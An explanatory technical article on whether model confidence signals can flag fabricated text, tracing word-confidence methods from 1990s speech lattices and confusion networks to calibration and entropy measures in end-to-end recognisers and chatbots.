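# Can model confidence signals flag fabricated text before people read it?

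## What a confidence flag is and how to tell whether it works

A confidence flag is a mark that software adds to machine-written text to warn readers that the text may be wrong. Speech recognisers and language models both compute probabilities as they produce text, and researchers have tried since the 1990s to turn these probabilities into warnings. The errors that most need a warning are passages that read well but have no basis in the audio, the source document or the facts. Most papers call these passages hallucinations, but "fabrication" is plainer and does not suggest that a machine perceives anything.

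Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) give an example from speech in *Careless Whisper*. In April and May 2023 they ran the same recordings through Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. In one clip the speaker says only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Both transcripts start with "Take the bread and add butter", but the April transcript continues with "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter", while the May transcript has a sentence about dipping sticks in egg wash.

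Chatbots invent references in much the same way. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning". DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different title, with a university and a year. The titles and years were all wrong. Newer models still invent references when they have no web search. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, had models supply a missing reference for passages of biomedical text. The five models released in 2026 named a paper that does not appear to exist in 35.3% of their responses.

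Readers can't detect these inventions from the prose alone. The mixing bowl follows naturally from bread and butter, and the dissertation title is plausible for a thesis in that field. Any warning before they read the text therefore has to come from how the system produced it.

### How a model writes

A modern recogniser like Whisper and a chatbot both write one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the audio or the question and everything it has written so far. A selection rule picks one token, the model adds it to the text, and the cycle starts again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product, which Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, write out as the starting point of their comparison of detectors:

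P(answer | question) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here pⱼ is the probability of the j-th token given the question and all the tokens before it. Multiplying the probabilities of ten tokens at 0.9 each gives about 0.35, so long answers look improbable even when each token was likely. Researchers therefore usually average the logarithms of the probabilities (the log-probabilities) over the number of tokens in the answer.

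A language model processes each token through dozens of stacked layers before it produces probabilities. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (Gupta and Buscaldi, 2026) describes each layer as refining the model's representation of the current token. That representation is a long vector of numbers, and its value at a given token and layer is called a hidden state. Only the last layer's vector becomes a probability distribution. The earlier ones may hold information that is missing from the distribution.

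The distribution measures how likely a piece of text is to come next, not whether it is true, and this limits every method for flagging fabrications. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a model can give a guess a high probability because the guess fits patterns in its training text.

### Invented, misheard, unsupported, false

Frieske and Shi (2024), in *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition*, define a fabrication in speech recognition as a transcript that is "semantically unrelated to the source utterance, yet still fluent and coherent". They contrast it with the ordinary phonetic error, or misrecognition, in which a wrong word resembles the right one. For example, "millimeter roughly one twenty fifth" becomes "miller made her roughly one twenty fifths", and a reader can guess what happened. In their example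 of a fabrication, a sentence about a Captain Lake who did not look like a London dandy becomes several lines of dialogue between an Annabel and her Aunt Rachel.

Word error rate, the usual measure of a recogniser's accuracy, doesn't capture this difference. It is the number of substituted, inserted and deleted words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript, so an invented word counts the same as a misheard one. Frieske and Shi trained one recogniser on data in which about 8% of the recordings had the wrong sentence attached. Its word error rate on clean test speech rose only from 7.27% to 8.47%, but it fabricated more often than before when they added a burst of noise to the start of each recording.

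The boundary between mishearing and invention is less clear in practice than in the definition. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) classes "this guy" for "the sky" as a mishearing and accepts a definition close to Frieske and Shi's, but points out that a missing connection to the speech is hard to measure. It therefore uses recordings that contain no speech, so any word in the transcript is invented. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) had annotators listen to real speech and mark any transcript fragment with no phonetic correspondence to the audio. This rule covers a stray "thank you" as well as an invented paragraph.

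Written answers raise a further difficulty, because an answer can fail to match either a source, such as a document the user supplied, or the facts about the world. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives an example of the second kind of failure, in which a chatbot asked for three important inventions of the twentieth century lists the airplane, the automobile and a "chromoflare device", which does not exist. An answer can also pass one test and fail the other. If a question asks for the capital of Australia, the answer key has only "Canberra", and the model writes "Canberra, founded in 1913", the date is true but the key does not support it.

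In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) formally define two criteria for hallucination. Under the faithfulness criterion, an answer is a hallucination if any of its claims lacks support in the reference. Under the factual criterion, it is a hallucination only if a claim contradicts the reference or a specific claim is untrue. They then compared automatic labels with human ones on 900 answers. Language models acting as judges mostly came closer to the human labels when their instructions asked about factual correctness instead of support from the reference. The choice of criterion affects every score a detector receives, because if the labels count a true detail as a fabrication, a detector that doesn't flag it is marked as having missed one. For summaries of a supplied document, however, support from the source is usually the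 right test, as Valjakka and colleagues say.

### Three places to look for a signal

The signal that takes the least computation to get is the model's output probabilities. A detector can use the log-probability of each token the model wrote, or the entropy of the distribution the token came from, which measures how widely the probability is spread. If four tokens share the probability equally, the entropy is 2 bits. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, it is about 0.24 bits. High entropy on a surname or a date is a reasonable cause for suspicion, but at the start of a sentence it may mean only that there are many good ways to begin.

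Another approach is to run the model several times on the same input and compare the results. In the two Whisper transcripts, the invented sentences differ between runs, so a comparison exposes them. Koenecke and colleagues used this method to find candidates for checking by hand. It misses the misrecognised "take", which appears in both runs. With a chatbot, the comparison has to look at meaning, because two answers can agree in different words. Semantic entropy does this by grouping sampled answers that mean the same thing and measuring the spread over the groups. Kalai and colleagues report one case where such a check would have worked well, in which a model gave three different wrong birthdays in three attempts. It would have worked badly in another, where a model asked for the number of Ds in DEEPSEEK, which is 1, answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials.

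The remaining signal comes from the hidden states, the vectors inside the model at each token. A researcher records these vectors for text with known fabrications and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the fabricated tokens from the rest. A trained probe adds very little computing time, but the method needs labelled examples and access to the model's internals, which customers of a closed commercial model do not have.

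Li and colleagues sort detectors by whether they need only the text, the model's probabilities, or its internals. The text-only group includes asking the model how confident it is. The researchers tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets and found that deeper access to the model raises the best achievable performance but doesn't guarantee a gain in any given setting.

Tools such as SAFE and FActScore check facts instead of measuring confidence. They split an answer into separate claims, search for evidence on each and judge the claim against what they find. They can catch falsehoods that the model wrote confidently, which no confidence signal can be relied on to do, but they take time and money. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, note that one sentence can yield tens of claims, each needing several searches. A second model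 that reads the finished text and marks its errors also falls outside the three kinds of signal. The detector in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) works this way and uses nothing from inside the model that wrote the text.

### From a score to a flag

Every confidence signal produces a number attached to a word, a span of words or an answer. If readers will see this number, it should be calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the words with a confidence of 0.9 should be correct. Calibration alone is not enough for flagging. A recogniser that gets 98% of its words right and gives every word a confidence of 0.98 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for finding the errors.

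A flag requires scores that separate fabrications from sound text and a threshold, the score above which the software raises a warning. Min and colleagues' detector gives each token a score between 0 and 1, flags those above 0.5, and joins neighbouring flagged tokens into a single span. Lowering the threshold catches more fabrications but also flags more sound text.

Three proportions describe a detector's performance. Recall is the share of fabrications it flags. The false positive rate is the share of sound items it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are fabrications, and it is the measure readers experience, because it determines how often a warning is worth heeding.

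In a hypothetical set of 1,000 spans, 20 are fabrications. A detector with 70% recall and a 10% false positive rate catches 14 of them and misses 6. It also wrongly flags 98 of the 980 spans that are not fabricated. The reader sees 112 flags, of which 14 are correct, so the precision is 12.5%.

Whether this detector is useful depends on the reader's job. An editor who would otherwise check all 1,000 spans can check the 112 flagged ones and find most of the fabrications. Fewer than 1 in 100 of the 888 unflagged spans are fabricated. A doctor skimming a note will find that seven out of eight warnings are groundless and may soon stop looking at them. Overall accuracy is a poor way to judge the detector, because it is correct on 896 spans, while a detector that never flagged anything would be correct on 980.

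The trouble lies in the rarity of fabrications. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the general formula, where p is the share of items that are fabrications:

precision = (p × recall) / (p × recall + (1 − p) × false positive rate)

If recall stays at 70% and the false positive rate at 10%, precision rises and falls with the share of fabrications. The table applies the formula to shares from three of the studies above and to the hypothetical case.

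| Source of the share | Fabrications per 1,000 | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper transcripts, Koenecke and colleagues | about 10 | 7 | 99 | 7% |
| Hypothetical example | 20 | 14 | 98 | 12.5% |
| HALAS test set, Barański and colleagues | 226 | 158 | 77 | 67% |
| References from 2026 models, Topaz and colleagues | 353 | 247 | 65 | 79% |

The same detector looks poor on ordinary transcripts and respectable on invented references. It would also look respectable on HALAS, a collection that Barański and colleagues built from recordings on which seven speech recognisers disagreed. They warn that its rate of fabrication does not reflect normal use, so a precision figure from a test set like this will not carry over to a working system.

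### Why a good AUC can mislead

Many papers avoid the problem of rarity by reporting AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen fabrication scores higher than a randomly chosen sound item, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Because each comparison pairs one fabrication with one sound item, AUC doesn't depend on how many there are of each.

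*A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026) tested detectors on five models with fabrication rates from 44.1% to 76.5%. It prefers AUC because the figures stay comparable across those rates, whereas measures built on precision can make a bad detector look good when fabrications are common. On the model with the highest rate, a method called RadFlag had an AUC of 0.37, which is worse than guessing, but its area under the precision-recall curve (roughly, its average precision over all levels of recall) was 0.73.

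When fabrications are rare, AUC can make a detector look more useful than it is. An AUC of 0.90 means that, on average, 10% of sound items score above a given fabrication, or 98 sound spans in the 1,000-span example. To reach even 50% precision at the same recall, the detector could raise only 14 false alarms, a false positive rate of 1.4%. Because AUC averages over all thresholds, it reveals little about performance at such low false positive rates.

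The hypothetical figures are close to real ones. Obeso and colleagues' best probe for the language model Llama-3.3-70B had an AUC of 0.90 on long answers and caught 72% of the fabricated names, dates and citations at a false positive rate of 10%. They consider this too unreliable for production use, even though their prompts were designed to elicit many fabrications.

Gupta and Buscaldi tested detectors on a rare target, the first token (onset) of each fabrication in text from a small model called SmolLM2. Onsets made up 265 of 10,985 tokens, or 2.4%. Three detectors reached AUCs between 0.90 and 0.93, and areas under the precision-recall curve between 0.33 and 0.37. Guessing would have scored 0.024 on the second measure, so the detectors did pick up a real signal. Their most precise detector found 23% of the onsets, and 54% of its flags were correct.

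## Word confidence from lattices of alternatives, 1990s and 2000s

Speech recognisers of the 1990s combined an acoustic model, which scored how well a stretch of sound fitted each word in a fixed vocabulary, with a separately trained language model, which scored how well the words went together. A decoder then searched for the sentence with the best combined score. The output had many errors, none of them marked. In an example from Kemp and Schaaf's *Estimating Confidence Using Word Lattices* (1997), a speaker says "Mary loves her little child" and the recogniser writes "Eight Mary loves her brittle child". An ideal confidence score would be 0 for "Eight" and "brittle" and 1 for the other four words.

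### Why the decoder's own score was no help

The decoder looks for the sentence that is most probable given the audio. Bayes' rule splits that probability into parts that the models can supply:

P(words | audio) = P(audio | words) × P(words) / P(audio)

The acoustic model supplies the first term and the language model the second. The decoder drops P(audio), the overall probability of the recording, because it is the same for every candidate sentence and doesn't affect their ranking. Lv, Wang and Lu (2002) explain in *Confidence Measures for Large Vocabulary Continuous Speech Recognition* that the remaining score ranks the candidates for one recording but doesn't measure how good the top candidate is. The score also can't be compared between recordings. A long, noisy recording that the system transcribed perfectly can easily score lower than a short, clean one that it got wrong.

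The acoustic score is a weak indicator of whether a word is right, even when divided by the word's duration. Kemp and Schaaf tested several quantities and found that the acoustic score per unit of time had a correlation of only 0.17 (ignoring the sign) with correctness, compared with 0.52 for the lattice-based probability described below.

Gillick, Ito and Young (1997), in *A Probabilistic Approach to Confidence Estimation and Evaluation*, took confidence to mean the probability that the recognised word is correct. Computing that probability requires restoring P(audio), which is the sum of the scores of every sentence that could have produced the recording. No recogniser can score every possible sentence, but the decoder has already considered many plausible ones, and researchers realised they could use these to approximate the sum.

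### From a lattice to a probability for each word

The decoder keeps many partial sentences as it searches and discards the unlikely ones, a step called pruning. Those that remain form a lattice, a graph in which each word hypothesis has a start time, an end time and a score, and links show which word can follow which. Every path from the beginning to the end is a candidate sentence. Lattices can be very large. The lattices of telephone conversations in *Finding consensus in speech recognition* (Mangu, Brill and Stolcke, 2000) had an average of 1,350 links for each word spoken.

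Frank Wessel, Ralf Schlüter, Klaus Macherey and Hermann Ney, of RWTH Aachen University, set out the best-known version of the method in 2001. Their confidence score is the word's posterior probability, meaning its probability once the audio has been taken into account:

P(word | audio) = (total score of the paths through that word) / (total score of all paths)

A path's score is the product of the acoustic and language-model probabilities of its words, and the denominator is an estimate of the missing P(audio) from the lattice.

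Suppose a lattice for a short recording has only three paths left. The word scores below are invented and much larger than real ones. For simplicity, each word has the same score whatever comes before it.

| Path | Score | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| send fifty dollars | 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.0005 | 0.5 |
| send fifteen dollars | 0.10 × 0.03 × 0.10 = 0.0003 | 0.3 |
| spend fifty dollars | 0.04 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.0002 | 0.2 |

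The word "fifty" is on the first and third paths, so its posterior is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. "Fifteen" gets 0.3, "send" gets 0.8, and "dollars", which appears on every path, gets 1.0. The decoder would output "send fifty dollars", and a threshold of 0.75 would flag "fifty" as doubtful.

A real lattice has far too many paths to list, so the Aachen method uses two sweeps, known together as the forward-backward algorithm. The forward sweep moves from the start of the recording to the end. At each word it adds up the forward sums of all the words that can come before it and multiplies the result by the word's own score. For "fifty" this gives (0.10 + 0.04) × 0.05 = 0.007. The backward sweep does the same from the end, and gives 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005. Multiplying the two sums covers every path through "fifty" at once, but counts the word's own score twice, so the method divides by it once and then by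 the total for the lattice:

posterior = (forward sum × backward sum) / (word score × total)

For "fifty" this is (0.007 × 0.005) / (0.05 × 0.001) = 0.7, the same as before. Each sweep visits every link once, no matter how many paths the links form.

In a real lattice, the same word can appear several times with slightly different timings. "Fifty" might start a few hundredths of a second later after "spend" than after "send", so the lattice holds it as two hypotheses with posteriors of 0.5 and 0.2, neither of which reflects the full support for the word. Wessel and his co-authors therefore added up the posteriors of all copies of the same word that overlap in time, which improved the scores significantly on all their test sets. The simplest way of adding them can give a total above 1, so they also tried counting only the copies that cover a single moment, such as the middle of the word.

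### Acoustic scaling

The probabilities are useless without an adjustment, because the acoustic model counts much the same evidence repeatedly. It cuts the recording into frames, typically 10 milliseconds apart, and treats each frame as independent evidence, even though neighbouring frames sound almost the same. Small differences between two candidate sentences therefore multiply over hundreds of frames, until the best path has nearly all the probability and every word on it has a posterior close to 1.

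The remedy is to multiply the logarithm of each acoustic score by a small constant before adding up the path probabilities. Wessel and colleagues got the best results with constants of about 0.05 or 0.06. Mangu and colleagues used 1/12 for telephone speech. Their decoder weighted the language model's log-probabilities by 12 and the acoustic log scores by 1. Dividing both weights by 12 keeps the sentences in the same order but spreads the probability more evenly among them.

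The toy lattice shows how much the posteriors depend on this constant. If its shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 were computed after dividing the scores by 12, the undivided scores would put 99.8% of the probability on the first path. The posterior of "fifty" would rise from 0.7 to 0.998, and no sensible threshold would flag it, even though the chosen words would be the same.

Researchers have to find the constant by trial and error on recordings set aside for tuning. So although the formula comes from probability theory, a posterior of 0.7 depends partly on that tuning, and it may mean something different on recordings unlike those.

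### How well the scores found errors

The usual test in this period tagged each word as "correct" if its posterior was above a threshold and "false" otherwise. The confidence error rate is the number of wrong tags divided by the number of words in the output. Its baseline is the rate from tagging every word as correct, which equals the share of output words that are wrong. Words that the recogniser left out don't count, because they aren't in the transcript to be tagged.

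The 2001 Aachen paper used five test sets: Dutch train-timetable enquiries, German appointment-making dialogues, English business news with vocabularies of 20,000 and 64,000 words, and English broadcast news. Lattice posteriors cut the confidence error rate by 19% to 35% relative to the baseline. They also did better than the main alternatives, including acoustic stability (how often a word still appears when the balance between the acoustic and language models changes) and hypothesis density (the number of competing links at that point in the lattice). *A comparison of word graph and n-best list based confidence measures* (Wessel, Macherey and Ney, 1999) had found the same ranking on three corpora.

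Other groups also found gains, using different languages and recognisers. Kemp and Schaaf tested German dialogues, and Lv and colleagues tested Mandarin. In *Error detection in confusion network*, Allauzen (2007) used ten hours of French radio news and combined the posterior with other features, such as the word's duration and the number of competing words.

| Test | Baseline | With confidence scores | Relative reduction |
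|---|---|---|---|
| German dialogues, Kemp and Schaaf, posterior alone | 14.7% | 12.0% | 18% |
| French radio news, Allauzen, combined features | 17.2% | 12.3% | 28% |
| Mandarin, Lv and colleagues, posterior alone | 49.6% | 18.8% | 62% |

The Mandarin result looks far better than the rest mainly because half the words were wrong, and flags are more often right when errors are common. When Lv and colleagues scored the words with an acoustic measure alone, the rate fell only to 33.4%. Computing the posteriors from a list of the best sentences gave 18.4%, slightly better than computing them from a lattice, so lattices, which the Aachen group preferred, were not always better.

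A confidence error rate counts missed errors and false alarms together, so it gives little idea of what a reader would see. In the German test, the posterior reduced the number of wrong tags from 147 to 120 per 1,000 words. It could have done so by catching 27 errors with no false alarms, or by catching 80 errors and flagging 53 correct words. Kemp and Schaaf report enough to work out the trade-off for their best system, a small neural network that used the lattice measures, 11 other measures and information about the neighbouring words. At a threshold where it accepted 90% of the correct words, more than 95% of the words it accepted were correct. Per 1,000 words, it therefore flagged at least 106 of the 147 errors, along with 85 correct words. Recall was at least 72%, the false positive rate was 10%, and a little over half the flags were right. The hypothetical detector described earlier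 had about the same recall and false positive rate, but only one in eight of its flags was right, because errors were seven times rarer.

Few of the early uses involved a human reader. In *Neural-Network Based Measures of Confidence for Word Recognition*, Weintraub, Beaufays and colleagues (1997) suggested using confidence to check transcripts typed by people, and also to adapt the recogniser to a new speaker. To adapt, the recogniser retrains on its own output, using confidence scores to leave out likely errors. According to RWTH Aachen's *Search*, a web page about the group's projects, this lowered the word error rate on German conversation from 22.6% to 21.5%. Selecting words with a poor confidence score can be worse than using them all. Lv and colleagues got an error rate of 37.6% when they retrained on everything, 36.6% when they selected words by lattice posterior, and 39.1% when they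 selected them by acoustic score.

### Confusion networks

A lattice is hard to read because its paths branch, rejoin and contain different numbers of words. Mangu and colleagues simplified it into what they called a confusion network, a chain of positions with a short list of alternative words at each. Their procedure first drops links with a posterior below 0.001. It then merges copies of the same word that overlap in time and adds up their posteriors. Finally, it groups different words that could fill the same position, giving priority to those that sound alike and have high posteriors. If some paths have no word at a position, their share of the probability goes to an empty entry.

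Their worked example has a speaker who says "I'm doing fine". The most probable sentence in the recogniser's list of ten is "I do inside", with a probability of 0.16, and all three of its words are wrong. Adding up the probabilities for each word gives these candidates:

| Spoken word | Candidates and posteriors |
|---|---|
| I'm | by 0.45, I 0.34 |
| doing | doing 0.49, do 0.29, don't 0.01 |
| fine | fine 0.28, inside 0.16, well 0.11, others 0.10 or less |

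The posteriors at each position add up to about 0.79, because the remaining probability belongs to sentences outside the ten. Taking the top word at each position gives "by doing fine", which has one error instead of three. On a test set of about 18,000 words of telephone conversation, the same rule lowered the word error rate from 38.5% to 37.3%.

The example is less encouraging for flagging errors. "By" is wrong but has a posterior of 0.45, while "fine" is right but has a posterior of 0.28. Any threshold high enough to flag "by" also flags "fine", and a threshold between 0.28 and 0.45 flags only "fine". A correct word can have a low posterior because the evidence for it is weak or because it has many alternatives.

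Over the whole test set, the networks separated reliable words from doubtful ones. A quarter of the positions had only one candidate, which was correct 97% of the time. Another quarter had two, and the higher-scoring one was correct 90% of the time. Since more than a third of all words were wrong or missing, an editor could have skimmed this half of the transcript and concentrated on the rest.

### Correcting scores that are too high

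Lattice posteriors tend to be too high even after scaling. The denominator should include every sentence that could have produced the audio, but it includes only those that survived pruning, so the denominator is too small.

Evermann and Woodland (2000) corrected this with a decision tree. The tree sorts words into groups with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the posterior is above a certain value. Each group gets a confidence equal to the share of its words that were correct in a set of transcribed recordings. If words with a posterior around 0.9 were right only 80% of the time, their new confidence is 0.8. Gillick and colleagues had used a regression model for a similar purpose, and Weintraub and colleagues had used a neural network.

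To measure the improvement, Evermann and Woodland used normalised cross entropy, a score proposed by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Kemp and Schaaf give the formula, which in slightly simpler notation is:

NCE = [H + (1/N) × (Σ log₂ c over correct words + Σ log₂ (1 − c) over wrong words)] / H

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Here c is the confidence given to a word, N is the number of words, and p is the share of words that are correct. H is the uncertainty left if one knows only the recogniser's overall accuracy, p. A system scores 0 if it gives every word a confidence of p. It scores 1 if it gives every correct word a confidence of 1 and every wrong word a confidence of 0. A negative score means the confidences are worse than using p for every word.

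Confident mistakes lower the NCE sharply. If eight words out of ten are correct and get a confidence of 0.95, while the two wrong words get 0.3, the NCE is 0.78. If one of the wrong words gets 0.99 instead, the NCE falls to −0.07. For comparison, Kemp and Schaaf's system scored 0.33 with lattice measures alone and 0.42 with all its features and the neighbouring words.

Evermann and Woodland improved the NCE on both broadcast news and telephone conversations. This makes the scores better estimates of the probability that a word is correct. But if a correction lowers every score without changing how the words rank, an editor who checks the lowest-scoring tenth of a transcript will check the same words as before.

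### Errors with no rival in the lattice

The posterior measures competition between the words in the lattice. It can be high for a wrong word if the right one isn't there.

This happens most obviously with words outside the vocabulary. In the toy lattice, "dollars" has a posterior of 1.0 because it is on all three paths. If the speaker said "dinars" and the vocabulary doesn't include that word, the recogniser has to choose something else, and "dollars" may be the only choice that fits the sound and the sentence. The wrong word then gets the highest possible score. Names are especially prone to this. Allauzen's recogniser had a vocabulary of 65,000 words, but new names appear in the news every week.

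Pruning can have the same effect on a word in the recogniser's vocabulary. If "dinars" scored badly in the first few frames, the decoder may have discarded it before processing the rest, and the backward sweep can't restore it. Mangu and colleagues used the correct transcripts to pick the most accurate path through each lattice, and the word error rate was still 9.5%, about a quarter of the rate for the recogniser's own output. Not all of these remaining errors would have had high confidence scores, since several wrong words can compete with one another, as "by" and "I" did for "I'm".

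Allauzen reported 18,472 errors among 107,602 words in French transcripts. Of these errors, 2,322, or one in eight, had a posterior above 0.95, high enough to look safe. Among all the words above 0.95, 4.7% were wrong.

Allauzen tried to find these confident errors with a separate classifier, trained only on words above 0.95. It could use the number of competitors, the language-model scores, the word's frequency and the same information about neighbouring words. It tagged 4.5% of words wrongly, hardly better than assuming that every word was right, so the recogniser's own data seem to have offered almost no further help in finding these errors. The final system accepted all words above 0.95, which limits its recall to 87% however well it handles the others. Below 0.95, the extra features cut the rate of wrong tags from 27.9% to 19.9%.

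### Why these recognisers seldom invented sentences

All these tests count every kind of wrong word together, and most were probably misrecognitions. The way the recognisers worked made fluent fabrications like those in Whisper transcripts unlikely.

A word could enter the lattice only if it covered a specific stretch of audio, and the acoustic model scored it on every frame of that stretch. To add "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter" after a remark about bread, such a recogniser would have needed two or three seconds of sound. If those seconds were silent, a model of silence would normally have scored higher on the same frames. If they contained other speech, the nine invented words would have had to fit it better than any other words in the vocabulary. The language model could raise the score of a fluent continuation, but it could not add words without audio for them to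 cover.

Mangu and colleagues' error counts are consistent with this. Their transcripts of telephone conversations had 4,365 substituted words, 1,837 missing words and 547 inserted words, so insertions made up only 8% of the errors. An invented sentence added to a transcript would appear as a run of insertions. The counts are indirect evidence, because an invention that replaced real speech would appear partly as substitutions.

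Having to account for every frame of audio did not fully protect lattice recognisers from producing false text. Music or background noise could be recognised as a few short words, and a strong language model could turn a badly heard phrase into a sensible one with a different meaning. Words outside the vocabulary came out as known words, which might be unrelated to the subject. But these errors generally kept some resemblance to the sound, and where the sound was ambiguous, the lattice often contained alternatives that lowered the confidence score. Later neural recognisers that write text directly from audio don't have to account for every frame, so the results from lattices may not hold for them.

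## Overconfidence in end-to-end speech recognisers, from the late 2010s

An end-to-end recogniser is a single neural network that turns audio directly into text. In one design, which Whisper also uses, an encoder converts the recording into a sequence of vectors, and a decoder produces the transcript one token at a time. An attention mechanism gives more weight to the parts of the recording that matter for the next token. Two other designs tie the text more closely to short frames of the audio. A CTC (connectionist temporal classification) network assigns a token or a "blank" to each frame, independently of the others. A transducer goes through the frames in order and bases each output on the text so far as well as the audio.

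### Why the lattice disappeared

Lattices are compact because their paths split and rejoin. In the toy lattice of the previous section, "fifty" had the same score after "send" as after "spend", so both paths could share it. A decoder that conditions each token on all the earlier text gives "fifty" a different probability in each case, and the difference affects every later word. The paths therefore can't rejoin, and the candidates form a tree that grows with every token. *Confidence Estimation for Attention-based Sequence-to-sequence Models for Speech Recognition* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2020) describes computing word posteriors over such a tree as computationally prohibitive.

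The obvious substitute was the probability that the decoder gave to the token it wrote. The decoder has a raw score, or logit, z for each token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

This probability is narrower than a lattice posterior because it reflects how well a token continues the text so far, regardless of later words. If that text is wrong, the next token can still be an almost certain continuation. After "Phila", for example, a recogniser will probably give "delphia" a probability close to 1 whether or not the speaker mentioned the city. Training makes this harder to correct, because the decoder usually receives the true transcript up to each token and is rarely trained to continue from its own mistakes. Li and colleagues point out that the decoder's calibration after a wrong token is therefore uncertain.

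### Why the probabilities cluster near 1

Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct token. This loss keeps falling as the probability rises from 0.9 to 0.999, even though the top choice is already right. A large network can therefore keep reducing its training loss by widening the gaps between logits, and it may produce the same wide gaps when it is wrong on new recordings. In *Fast Entropy-Based Methods of Word-Level Confidence Estimation*, Laptev and Ginsburg (2022) call a recogniser overconfident if the median probability of its wrong predictions is above 0.9, and say this is typical of overtrained CTC and transducer models.

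Li and colleagues compared an older recogniser with an end-to-end one. Both were trained on the same 100 hours of audiobooks and had word error rates of 7% to 8%. The researchers kept only the utterances with confidence above a threshold. As they raised the threshold, the error rate of the remaining utterances fell steadily for the older system, but jumped at high thresholds for the end-to-end system because some of its most confident transcripts were badly wrong.

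The probabilities also depend on how the network was trained. Label smoothing, a common technique, sets the training target for the correct token below 1, at about 0.8 in this experiment. When Li and colleagues trained without label smoothing, the normalised cross entropy (NCE) rose from −0.195 to 0.106 on clear recordings but fell from 0.131 to −0.131 on harder ones. This is probably because probabilities near 0.8 are too low when more than 90% of the words are right, but about correct when 80% are.

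A single recogniser can be overconfident about some tokens and underconfident about others. Jia and Van hamme (2026), in *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR*, trace part of the problem to beam search, in which the recogniser keeps several partial transcripts and picks the one with the best total score. The chosen transcript sometimes contains a token that was the second or third choice at its step. A token ranked r-th can't have a probability above 1/r, so a second choice never has a probability above 0.5, even when it is correct.

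They sorted tokens into groups with similar confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its accuracy. On clear audiobook recordings, the average gap (the expected calibration error) was only 1.75 percentage points, but the largest gap for any group was 20 points. On Common Voice, a collection of sentences read aloud by volunteers, the average gap was 16 points and the largest was 35. The recogniser was trained only on audiobooks and got nearly half the words wrong on Common Voice.

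Noise has a similar effect once it is loud enough. Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, added wordless noise with the rhythm of speech to 400 sentences and transcribed them with a medium-sized Whisper model. When the speech was 5 to 10 decibels louder than the noise, 5% of tokens were wrong but had a probability of at least 0.7. When the noise was 15 to 18 decibels louder than the speech, the figure was 22%.

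### Temperature and entropy

Temperature scaling is the simplest repair. It divides every logit by the same number T before the softmax:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A temperature T above 1 flattens the distribution, and a T below 1 sharpens it. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, a T of 2 changes them to 0.80, 0.12 and 0.08. The tokens keep the same ranking, so the transcript doesn't have to change. Scaling down the acoustic scores in a lattice had much the same effect, and researchers tune T, like that scaling constant, on recordings with known transcripts.

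Another fix replaces the top probability with the entropy of the whole distribution. Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.6. The remaining 0.4 might all belong to one other token, or it might be split evenly among 40. The top probability is the same in both cases, but the entropy is 0.97 bits in the first and 3.1 bits in the second.

In *An Evaluation of Word-Level Confidence Estimation for End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition*, Oneață, Caranica and colleagues (2021) compared these repairs on one recogniser's transcripts. They also tried dropout, which here means running the network 64 times with random parts switched off and averaging the probabilities. The table gives their results for TED talks, where the word error rate was 13.3%. The average precision measures how well each method found wrong words.

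| Token score, summed over each word | AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0.800 | 0.400 |
| Log-probability, with temperature | 0.811 | 0.409 |
| Entropy | 0.776 | 0.350 |
| Entropy, with temperature | 0.835 | 0.422 |
| Entropy, with temperature and dropout | 0.855 | 0.436 |

Entropy did worse than the plain log-probability until the researchers added a temperature. Adding dropout then improved results modestly but required 64 times the computation. Even the best combination raised average precision by less than four points.

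Laptev and Ginsburg looked for a measure that reacts more strongly to small amounts of doubt. They used Tsallis entropy, which has an adjustable constant α:

H = (1 − Σ pᵢ^α) / (α − 1)

As α approaches 1, this becomes ordinary entropy. Lower values give more weight to unlikely tokens, much as a higher temperature does. The researchers then converted the entropy to a confidence between 0 and 1, where H_max is the entropy when all tokens are equally likely:

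confidence = (e^(−H) − e^(−H_max)) / (1 − e^(−H_max))

Ordinary entropy gives a confidence of 0.79 for the probabilities 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01. Tsallis entropy with α = 1/3, the value that worked best, gives 0.36.

With a CTC recogniser, this measure raised the average precision for wrong words from 0.15 to 0.31 on clear audiobook recordings and from 0.32 to 0.47 on harder ones, compared with multiplying the top probabilities. But its scores are poorly calibrated. With a transducer, the expected calibration error on the harder recordings was 29 points, and the NCE was −2.22. A score of 0.36 therefore doesn't mean a word has a 36% chance of being correct, though the scores can still help to rank words for checking.

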